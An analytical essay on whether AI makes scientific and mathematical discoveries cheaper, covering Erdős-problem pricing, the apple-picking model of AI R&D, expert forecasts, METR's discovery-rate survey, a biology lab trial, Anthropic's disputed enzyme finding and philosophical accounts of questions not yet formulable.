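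### Why the easiest problems distort the trend

Suppose four open problems would cost $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to solve with today's model, and nobody will spend more than $1,000 on one. The model solves the two cheapest, at an average of $550. The next generation cuts every cost fivefold, so the remaining two problems cost $2,000 and $20,000, and it solves neither. Another fivefold cut brings them to $400 and $4,000, and the cheaper one is solved. The published average has fallen only 1.4-fold, from $550 to $400, while the cost of solving each problem has fallen 25-fold.

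A trend in published prices can be too pessimistic, because the cheap problems leave the list and the spending limit hides the expensive ones. A count of solved problems can be too optimistic, because people try each much better model on a backlog of problems built up over decades, and many are solved in the first few weeks after its release. That pace can't last unless the next model makes a similar backlog solvable.

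Success rates have the same weakness. In May, Google DeepMind's system tried all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available and solved nine, or 2.5 per cent. In September, Astra solved 3 per cent of the 68 problems that Bloom had picked as the hardest and most interesting of those remaining. The rates are almost equal, but the two sets of problems were chosen differently.

AI hasn't solved problems strictly in order from easy to hard. Most of the Erdős problems it had solved were obscure, but Bloom names three exceptions: the distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers. The problems that are easy for a model may differ from those mathematicians had thought easy.

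### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take the phrase "low-hanging fruit" literally. They work at METR, and their subject is how far AI agents can improve AI software. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower part of the tree. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach. People and agents find apples at rates r_H and r_A per dollar, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each. The share of apples left on the tree is then

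λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the easier problems, which both agents and people can solve, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can solve. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the agents make quick progress and then get stuck.

We can apply this to a list of open problems. Suppose that a model is able to solve 100 problems out of 1,000, that nobody knows which ones, and that the first solution costs $1,000. As the solvable problems run out, more of the money goes to hopeless attempts:

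price of the next solution = $1,000 × 100 ÷ (solvable problems left)

The price is $2,000 after 50 solutions, $10,000 after 90 and $100,000 for the last one. If a new model can solve 200 of the original 1,000, then 101 solvable problems remain just before that last solution, and the price drops back to about $990, even if tokens cost the same and the model is no faster. The price would fall a hundredfold between just before and just after the release, but the first solution from each model would cost almost the same. The extrapolation formula's smooth curve doesn't capture these rises and falls because it gives every problem a finite price from the start.

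Cunningham and Shetty also work out when a buyer should stop paying for agents and go back to paying people. If agents are the better buy at first, the switch comes when spending on them reaches

x_A = (1 ÷ r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ) × r_H)]

If agents can solve half of the problems, and solve those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, the buyer should stop paying for agents once they have solved eight-ninths of that half. The most expensive solutions a model could have found will then be missing from the price record.

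Tao compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In a mountain range, the machines clear all the lowest walls, and after the next big advance in the models, "a few more will be breached." He adds that the tools are bad at making partial progress that others can build on.

The apple-picking model treats every apple as independent, but in mathematics one solution can make others easier, as the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture did. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries make room for new ones by agents. They also expect frequent releases to make the jumps look smooth in practice. When they wrote their essay in April 2026, they thought agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. Results from the following months suggest that the reach of the best systems has grown a great deal since. Forecasting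 the next generations requires knowing how much λ grows with each one, and nobody has measured this for mathematics.

### Cheaper products and dearer research

Many manufactured products have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate. On an experience curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling. At that rate, ten doublings bring the cost down to 11 per cent of the original. *How much has discovery accelerated?* plots the unit costs of some of the 66 technologies in a Santa Fe Institute database, as a baseline from before modern AI. Tokens are also this kind of product, since a data centre makes the same thing over and over.

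A scientific problem only has to be solved once, and research into new ones has often become more expensive over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though tools such as DNA sequencing had become far cheaper over the same period. This pattern is called Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

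A similar example from mathematics is the multiplication of two large square tables of numbers. The work needed grows as a power of the tables' size, and mathematicians have been trying to lower the exponent since the 1960s. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that they lowered it from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, but that six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only another 0.0024.

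Economists often describe the effect with an equation that Cunningham and Shetty also use. If A is the stock of ideas and R is current research effort, then

growth rate of A ∝ R^γ × A^(−β)

They call the last factor "fishing out", meaning that the more ideas people have already found, the more slowly the stock grows for the same effort. The stock is therefore roughly proportional to total past research, suitably adjusted, raised to the power 1/β. If β is 3, total research must grow eightfold to double the stock.

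Under Eroom's law, the cost of developing a new drug has risen by about 8 per cent a year, while the price of reaching a given test score falls at least fivefold a year on most estimates. If open problems got harder at the same pace as drug development, solutions would still become cheaper very quickly. But the 8 per cent is the rise that remained after savings from better tools, so it measures H^s ÷ G, not H alone. People also moved on to harder problems slowly, whereas AI developers went from minor Erdős problems in January to the Riemann hypothesis in November.

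Drugs stayed expensive partly because clinical trials did not become cheaper along with the laboratory tools. In mathematics, refereeing could keep the total cost high in the same way. Suppose a solution costs $10,000 in computing and $900 for referees. After three generations with a G of 5, computing costs $80 but the referees still cost $900. The total has fallen elevenfold instead of 125-fold, and cheaper computing can save at most another $80.

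### What people have forecast

In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It based this on its own research progress but published no data. OpenAI sells the models and gains from high expectations, yet its forecast for 2026 was too cautious, since ten months later it announced a solution to a Millennium Problem. In September 2026 OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern" on schedule, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These forecasts all concern ability, and the only price figure in them is OpenAI's claim that prices had fallen fortyfold a year in the past.

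Noam Brown of OpenAI called the Navier–Stokes run a "very expensive process" and said running costs tend to drop as companies become more efficient, according to Metz in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The record of falling prices supports his claim for G. However, he gave no rate or date, and his remark doesn't cover the cost of harder problems.

His colleague Sébastien Bubeck measures progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can imitate. According to The Decoder, Bubeck says it has grown from minutes to days or even a week in two years, and that weeks and months come next. Longer thinking usually takes more tokens. If his figures mean ten minutes and a 40-hour working week, thinking time grew 240-fold, or about 15-fold a year. If token use grew in proportion and the price of a given amount of thinking fell tenfold a year, the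 longest tasks would have become about one and a half times as expensive each year. His forecast is therefore compatible with rising prices for the hardest problems.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made the boldest prediction. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which calls his view extreme, reports that in August 2026 he expected more than 1,000 proved conjectures a month and faster growth after that. By the end of the year he expected at least a million, and solutions to about 99 per cent of all questions open at the time. To get from 1,000 in August to a million by December, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month. The website Left to Solve reported 2,616 solved problems in November, and by late October AI and people together had settled a quarter of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Unless December is extraordinary, his forecast of a million will be too high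 by a factor of hundreds.

None of these forecasts gives a cost per solved problem. Nobody appears to have published one for successive model generations using a method others could check. One missing piece is how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for research on it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Aigazine reports that the panel's figure for 2030 was 20 per cent. The institute collected the answers between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to LEAP (2025), and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year later. If the yearly chance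 was constant, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 means only a 4 or 5 per cent chance in the first year.

Other forecasters were cautious too. In *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, isinlor (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether AI would be the one to solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, and in November 2025 their forecast was 38 per cent. The play-money market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* used a list of famous open conjectures from Wikipedia, and in December 2025 its traders put the chance that AI would solve one before 2027 at 13 per cent.

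Mathematicians also underestimated AI's progress. Bubeck recalls a conference about a year and a half before his interview at which 80 per cent of attendees thought that larger language models could never solve open research problems. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from January 2026, Daniel Litt says he expects models to settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures given something like a million attempts. That same month, Ivanisvili and Seven's database already put the success rate on Erdős problems at 1 to 2 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* considers Litt's assessment of the models obsolete by May.

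One surprise doesn't prove that a 20 per cent forecast was wrong, since one in five such events should happen. Several misses in the same direction seem like stronger evidence, but they aren't independent. All these forecasters underestimated the same burst of progress in 2026, so treating their misses separately counts one mistake several times. Naskręcki overestimated progress when he extrapolated that burst to the end of the year.

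A forecast of cost per solved problem would need a careful definition of "solved", because whether a forecast came true can depend on its wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters' median date was December 2035. The Navier–Stokes proof may not count, because OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between groups of agents. In *Hurtling through 2026*, someone who predicted that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal can't decide whether that has happened. AI agents have settled more than a dozen real open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

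After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Andrei Sobolevsky of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology predicted that most or all of the remaining Millennium Problems would be solved within five to ten years. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* quotes him as saying that he will probably be wrong and that everyone can laugh at his forecast in 2036.

### The data a sound trend would need

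To estimate G for open problems, testers would have to give successive models the same long list, with the same harness and budget. Suppose one generation solves 3 per cent of such problems and the next solves 6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 745

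problems per model. Giving both models the same problems reduces this number somewhat, but Bloom's website had only 652 unsolved problems in September. At $300 per attempt, 745 problems cost about $224,000 per model, slightly more than Epoch AI's total spending on Astra.

Each model should also make several attempts at several budgets, because costs vary so much between runs. An unsolved problem still provides a lower bound on its price, namely the amount spent. Statisticians call such data censored and have standard methods for including them, which would correct much of the distortion from solving easy problems first. To estimate H, mathematicians would have to rate the difficulty of every problem before any model tries it. The list must also be long enough to stay useful after testers drop contaminated problems.

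Token counts are more useful than dollar amounts because prices change. The prices *LEVER* used to rank the PutnamBench problems are no longer available. *LEVER* could rank them only because NearAI had published the tokens and time for every attempt. For open problems, OpenAI probably has the largest such record. If it published the token counts for all of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for the October release, including the failures, others could calculate a starting price for one generation and then measure G when the next model attempted the problems that remained unsolved.

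## Does the trend hold outside mathematics?

Hardly anyone has published a cost per solution in other fields. The closest substitute is the rate of discovery, which should have risen if AI had made discoveries much cheaper.

### METR's survey of discovery rates

In August 2026, METR plotted every series of discoveries it could find and looked for a change in slope, with January 2026 as the most likely date. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* defines a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, with or without AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked their work as well as it could, but warns that mistakes probably remain.

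Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, show the sharpest rise. In the table, cURL is a program for transferring data and OpenSSL is an encryption library. The last column compares the 2026 rate, if it holds for the whole year, with 2025.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times 2025 |
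| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed, 9 possible | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

The newly found flaws are often minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers can start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may narrow.

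METR thinks mathematics has probably sped up too, but finds this harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this doesn't establish that mathematicians are discovering more, only that they are writing more. Solutions to the Erdős problems have also increased, but METR had to date each one by the paper cited on Bloom's site, and Bloom warns against using the site this way. Solutions also rose in 2024, which METR can't explain.

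Older lists of problems give cleaner evidence, but AI has helped to solve few of the problems on them. By August, it had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, from a list that Stephen Smale drew up in 1998, and one and a half of the 100 open problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. From 2019 to 2025, people solved just under two of Green's problems a year.

Several of these series are probably out of date. METR's chart of the Millennium problems has one solution, from 2002–03, and six open problems. OpenAI's answer to the forced Navier–Stokes problem and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add two solutions within three months. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Smale's list and David Hilbert's 1900 list, where METR found no solutions credited to AI. Two or three entries are still too few to fit a trend.

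METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to beat a numerical record. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster. In the nanoGPT competition, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. AI produced five of the improvements, but they account for a small share of the progress. An AI system did set the record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, cutting the time from 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

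Progress on MIPLIB, a library of scheduling and planning problems, peaked in 2019 and 2020. The record for the Hutter Prize, which rewards compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, has stood since October 2023, though the prize's rules exclude the graphics chips that large models need. Gurobi, a commercial program for problems like those in MIPLIB, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its last four yearly releases. The latest came out in 2025, so this series can't show an effect that began in 2026. The matrix-multiplication exponent, the seventh series, has hardly fallen since 2010.

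METR calls the lack of acceleration a puzzle, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computation. METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

- People may spend far more on AI in some fields. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
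- Some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models, because of how developers train them or because of the problems themselves.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret, especially those that make AI cheaper to train or run.
- Poor records may hide an acceleration.

Poor records can't explain Stockfish, since a tester plays every new version against the same opponent 20,000 times. Secrecy could plausibly explain AI training methods, but it is less plausible for public competitions whose entrants want credit. Low spending doesn't seem to explain nanoGPT either, because Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes, jokes about how many tokens people have spent on it for so little improvement. The most likely explanation is difficulty. Engineers have competed over these records for years and have probably found most of the easy improvements, whereas old software is full of flaws that nobody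 had looked for. But nobody has measured how much people spend on AI in each field, so this explanation remains uncertain.

A computer can cheaply check an entry in any of these competitions, so cheap checking alone doesn't make discoveries come faster.

### When the verifier is an experiment

Where checking an answer takes an experiment, let each attempt cost a in computation and e for the experiment. If attempts succeed with probability p, a solution costs on average

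(a + e) ÷ p

Suppose a is $100, e is $5,000 and p is 5 per cent. A solution then costs ($100 + $5,000) ÷ 0.05 = $102,000. If computation became free, a solution would still cost $100,000. The table shows what happens if computation gets five times cheaper with each model generation.

| Generation | Computation per attempt | No experiment, p = 5% | $5,000 experiment, p = 5% | $5,000 experiment, p doubles each time |
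|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 | $2,000 | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| After 1 | $20 | $400 | $100,400 | $50,200 |
| After 2 | $4 | $80 | $100,080 | $25,020 |
| After 3 | $0.80 | $16 | $100,016 | $12,502 |

Without an experiment, the price falls 125-fold. With one, it falls by 2 per cent unless the success rate also improves.

Screening candidates before testing them can raise the success rate. In this example, 50 of 1,000 candidates would work. Suppose a model discards 90 per cent of the bad ones but also 20 per cent of the good ones. The laboratory then tests 135 candidates, of which 40 succeed. The experiments cost $675,000 and the computation $100,000, or about $19,400 per solution, less than a fifth of the original price. Making the computation ten times cheaper as well would only reduce this to about $17,100. Cheaper tokens would help more if the laboratory used them to screen more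 carefully. Even with perfect screening, each solution would need one $5,000 experiment.

Screening saves money only if the model predicts well. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes a project in which Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used 40 million chemical simulations to train a model to search for porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics doubted that the chosen materials would bind the gas well, and one wished that the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more." A team member replied that the group had been trying out methods and had not claimed to have conclusively identified new materials.

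### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

The best-controlled evidence on whether AI raises the success rate of laboratory work comes from a study of beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, including growing cells, copying DNA and producing a virus. They had no instructor or written protocol and had to choose their own materials. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

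The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at this, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance could itself depend on how well the work was going.

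Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues later pooled the results in a statistical model. They estimate that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the $102,000 example, that increase would lower the price to about $72,000. Even an increase at the top of the interval would lower it only to about $39,000.

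The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped people start tasks they didn't have time to finish. But for the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is only indirect evidence about discovery, because the participants were trying to carry out known procedures. The models it used are also more than a year old, so it probably understates what current models could add.

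### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA. It is a bacterial defence against viruses, and biologists later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

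Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours going through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems down to 20, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Human scientists then made the system in the lab and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA.

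The agents processed 210 million tokens of biological data. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $10,500, or $525 for each of the 20 candidates. The real figure could be lower, because reading tokens usually costs less than writing them, or higher if the count leaves out what the agents wrote. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of the experiments or of running the laboratory.

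It is also unclear what the money bought. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that nobody yet knows what the system does, that other scientists had not reviewed the paper, and that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the claim of novelty applies only to the repeats and the extra protein.

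Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's Russian article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* also reports his claims that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them for training.

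Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations. Both sides may be right, since Mestre's findings were unpublished and two groups can find the same pattern in public data. If so, the agents took 21 hours to reach something a human group had worked on for years, or at least the part that can be found in the data. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the $10,500 cost leaves out most of the work. Outsiders can't tell which happened, just as they couldn't with Buckmaster's drafts on the Euler equations.

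### Checking an automated scientist

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that analyses data and writes reports on what it finds. An average report contains three or four proposed discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. Evaluators found that 85 per cent of the statements about data analyses were accurate, but only 57 per cent of those that interpreted the results. The developers suspect that the system confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

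Even at the higher rate, a proposed discovery with 25 claims would contain three or four mistakes on average. If the mistakes were independent, fewer than one in fifty such discoveries would be free of them. Somebody has to find the mistakes before deciding whether to pay for an experiment, so checking is part of e even though it needs no laboratory. *Kosmos* also notes that its evaluation doesn't show whether the system chose the analyses most likely to lead to something interesting, and that repeated runs may not reach the same discoveries.

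Robots could make experiments cheaper. ChemAgents has used a language model to run a robotic chemistry platform, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field. A published cost per discovery from such a laboratory would show whether e is falling, but none seems to exist yet.

### Tests on scientific questions

Tests of scientific ability are more common than priced discoveries, but most of the available results come from models that are now old. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to break real research projects into typical steps, and wrote 1,125 questions about those steps. The best models of 2025 scored 71 per cent in biology, 75 per cent in materials science and 60 per cent in both chemistry and physics. By comparison, GPT-5 had scored 86 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the test used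 in many of the falling-price estimates. GPT-5 was also very uneven, scoring 85 per cent on planning how to make a molecule but 23 per cent on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

Two of these results bear on cost. Song and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores barely rose when it was set to reason longer, although the gain in chemistry, from 53 to 60 per cent, is not trivial. They also found that the leading models tended to fail on the same questions. If two models each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both fail on only 16 per cent. If they always fail together, both fail on 40 per cent, and paying for a second model gains nothing. The real models were between these two cases.

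The 2026 AI Index collects similar scores for longer tasks. On PaperArena, a test of research tasks, the best agent scored 38.8 per cent and experts with doctorates scored 83.5 per cent. The best models scored below 20 per cent when they tried to replicate whole astrophysics papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored about 17 per cent on a test of real bioinformatics analyses. These scores show only what past models could do. The same chapter places long-standing Erdős conjectures "well beyond current capabilities", but OpenAI disproved the distance conjecture in May. Stanford HAI's point that AI can propose far more than scientists have the resources to test is likely to hold for longer.

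More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on AI research itself in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both answers.

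Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents ran on models that GPT-6 Astra and others have since overtaken. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that cheap experiments are enough. An AI experiment is often only a computer run, so the agents could run many, but they didn't produce an answer that experts on the question would accept.

### AI as a search over combinations

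Agrawal and colleagues, who are economists, offer a model that separates these difficulties. They treat research as four stages, each of them a search: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Their measure of scientific productivity is the product

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, β measures how well it finds ideas, γ is the chance that one test succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can do per period. A search therefore takes 1/γ tests on average, as in the cost formula, where p corresponds to γ.

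New ideas come from combining old ones. With A existing ideas there are 2^A − 1 possible combinations: 1,023 for ten ideas and more than a million for twenty. Nobody can search them all, so the model assumes that the number a team can usefully search is

J = A × ln 2

which is about 7 for ten ideas and 14 for twenty. If each of these has a small chance of being good enough, the chance of finding an idea grows roughly in proportion to A. Agrawal and colleagues choose this assumption because it keeps growth steady and makes the model easy to handle. It also rules out one of the more dramatic possibilities, that AI might let people search a much larger share of the combinations.

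The conditions for the design stage follow Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who says AI suits problems with a huge number of combinations, a clear measure of success and plenty of real or simulated data. These conditions lead to different predictions for different fields.

| Field | Where AI should help most | What should limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Searching genomes, designing proteins | Validating and interpreting predictions |
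| Materials science | Proposing compounds with given properties | Making and measuring them |
| Medicine | Finding candidate drugs | Clinical trials and regulation |
| Theoretical physics | Modelling systems, checking derivations | New concepts, with no data to learn from |
| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | Choosing worthwhile conjectures |
| Machine learning | Designs that a computer can test at once | Telling real advances from flukes |

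The biology row has some support. According to a 2024 study they cite, specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, because they needed people to check and interpret its predictions. The enzyme search also fits, since agents went through the databases in a day but the function of what they found is still unknown.

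The predictions for mathematics identified the right stage but underestimated the gain. In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues' main example was success on competition problems. AI has so far done less well in machine learning than the model suggests, even though testing there is fast. METR found no clear acceleration in the public training competitions, and the agents in the NeurIPS test failed. Both results predate the newest AI models, and laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries private.

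The economists also assume in their model that human judgement will remain necessary for about the next ten years, particularly where data are sparse. They give reasons, such as the difficulty of telling an interesting anomaly from noise, but they don't derive the assumption from the model. If AI acquired that judgement, the limits in the right-hand column would loosen, though clinical trials would still take time.

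The four stages affect output differently. Suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a question in a given month, and a 20 per cent chance of then finding an idea worth testing. It makes one discovery every ten months on average, provided it can do all the tests it needs. If each idea takes 100 tests and a scientist can do ten a month, the team needs ten people. With a better model that halves the number of tests, it needs only five, which doubles the discoveries per scientist. But the team still makes one discovery every ten months unless it finds questions or ideas more often.

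## What does it mean that a problem cannot yet be formulated?

Scientists have answered many questions that nobody could have stated earlier, because people lacked something they needed to state them. What they lacked differed from case to case. Agrawal and colleagues' model of research leaves this out. In the model, a team has some chance of finding a question each month, as if every question were already there to be noticed.

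### Attention, concepts, data or mental capacity

Sometimes people could already state a problem but have not turned their attention to it. Erdős's 1946 question about unit distances in the plane would have made sense to Euclid two thousand years earlier, but nobody seems to have asked it. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, gives the example of Aristotle's claim in *History of Animals* that the mayfly walks on four legs. A reader who trusted this claim could have discovered the mistake by looking at a mayfly.

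In other cases the concepts are missing. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler studied the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for real numbers s. When s is greater than 1, every term is positive, so the sum is never zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, where it does have zeros, and conjectured where they lie. Until someone defined this extended function, nobody could ask about its zeros. *What Science Cannot Know*, in First Things, quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher as saying that our questions "cannot outreach the limited horizons of our concepts". The ancient Romans had no concept of an electronic computer, so they couldn't ask how computers would change society.

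People may also lack data, or the instruments to collect them. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes first liquefied helium in 1908, which let him cool metals to within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 1911 his laboratory found that the electrical resistance of mercury suddenly vanishes at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists had already debated how resistance behaves in extreme cold, and Lord Kelvin expected it to rise. They could have asked why it suddenly vanishes, but they had no reason to think that it did. The discovery made the question clear, but a satisfactory explanation came only in 1957, after physicists had developed quantum mechanics.

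The remaining possibility is that human minds could not grasp a question at all. There can be no example from human history, because anyone who understood the question would show that humans can grasp it. The nearest comparison is with other species. A dog can't wonder whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, and more time or training would not seem to help.

### Meno's paradox

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates rejects one attempt after another to define virtue. Meno then asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: a man can't search for what he knows, because he already has it, and he can't search for what he doesn't know, because "he does not know what to look for" (translation given in Haslanger, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*).

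Plato's own reply is that learning is recollection. Socrates asks a slave boy to double the area of a square. The boy first doubles the sides, which makes the area four times as large, but after more questions from Socrates he arrives at the square drawn on the diagonal. Socrates suggests that the boy's soul knew the answer before birth and has now remembered it. This might explain how the boy recognises the answer, but not how his soul first learned it.

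A better reply depends on the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. A searcher needs only enough true beliefs to identify the target. Someone looking for a lost key may know nothing about where it is, but believe correctly that it is small, made of metal and somewhere in the house. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, considers this reply central to Plato's solution.

Wilholt avoids the paradox by arguing that researchers aim at questions. If ignorance consisted of unknown truths, a researcher would have to know a truth before aiming at it. Suppose Sue and Sally are married to each other, but Tom doesn't know whom either of them is married to. Tom has two questions, although a single fact answers both, and he can pursue either without having that fact in mind.

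This works well for open problems. Mathematicians could say exactly what would count as a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows long before anyone had found one. The paradox still applies when people can't state the question. In *Ignorance and Investigation*, Vogt and Haas give the example of someone who asks how to live well. She may have to acquire new concepts and learn to notice new features of situations before she can say what she doesn't know.

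### Sylvain Bromberger on answers nobody can conceive

Knowing that one is ignorant takes some knowledge. Wilholt develops an account by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger (1924–2018) into five conditions for being aware of one's ignorance about a question:

- One can state the question, or at least understand it.
- One doesn't know a correct answer.
- The question has a correct answer.
- One believes that one doesn't know the answer.
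- One believes that the question has an answer.

Each condition can fail separately. Columbus could ask how far Japan was from the Canary Islands, but he wrongly thought he already knew. The question of why yellow bile causes warm diseases is easy to understand but has no correct answer, because it relies on a false theory of medicine.

Even when all five conditions hold, people's ignorance can vary in depth. In Bromberger's example, two prisoners, John and Tom, escape through tunnels. John's guards see two obvious places where he could have put the earth, and only need to learn which he used. Tom's guards can't think of any way he could have got rid of his. Bromberger calls their state a p-predicament, in which a person believes that a question has a right answer but can think of no answer without decisive objections to it.

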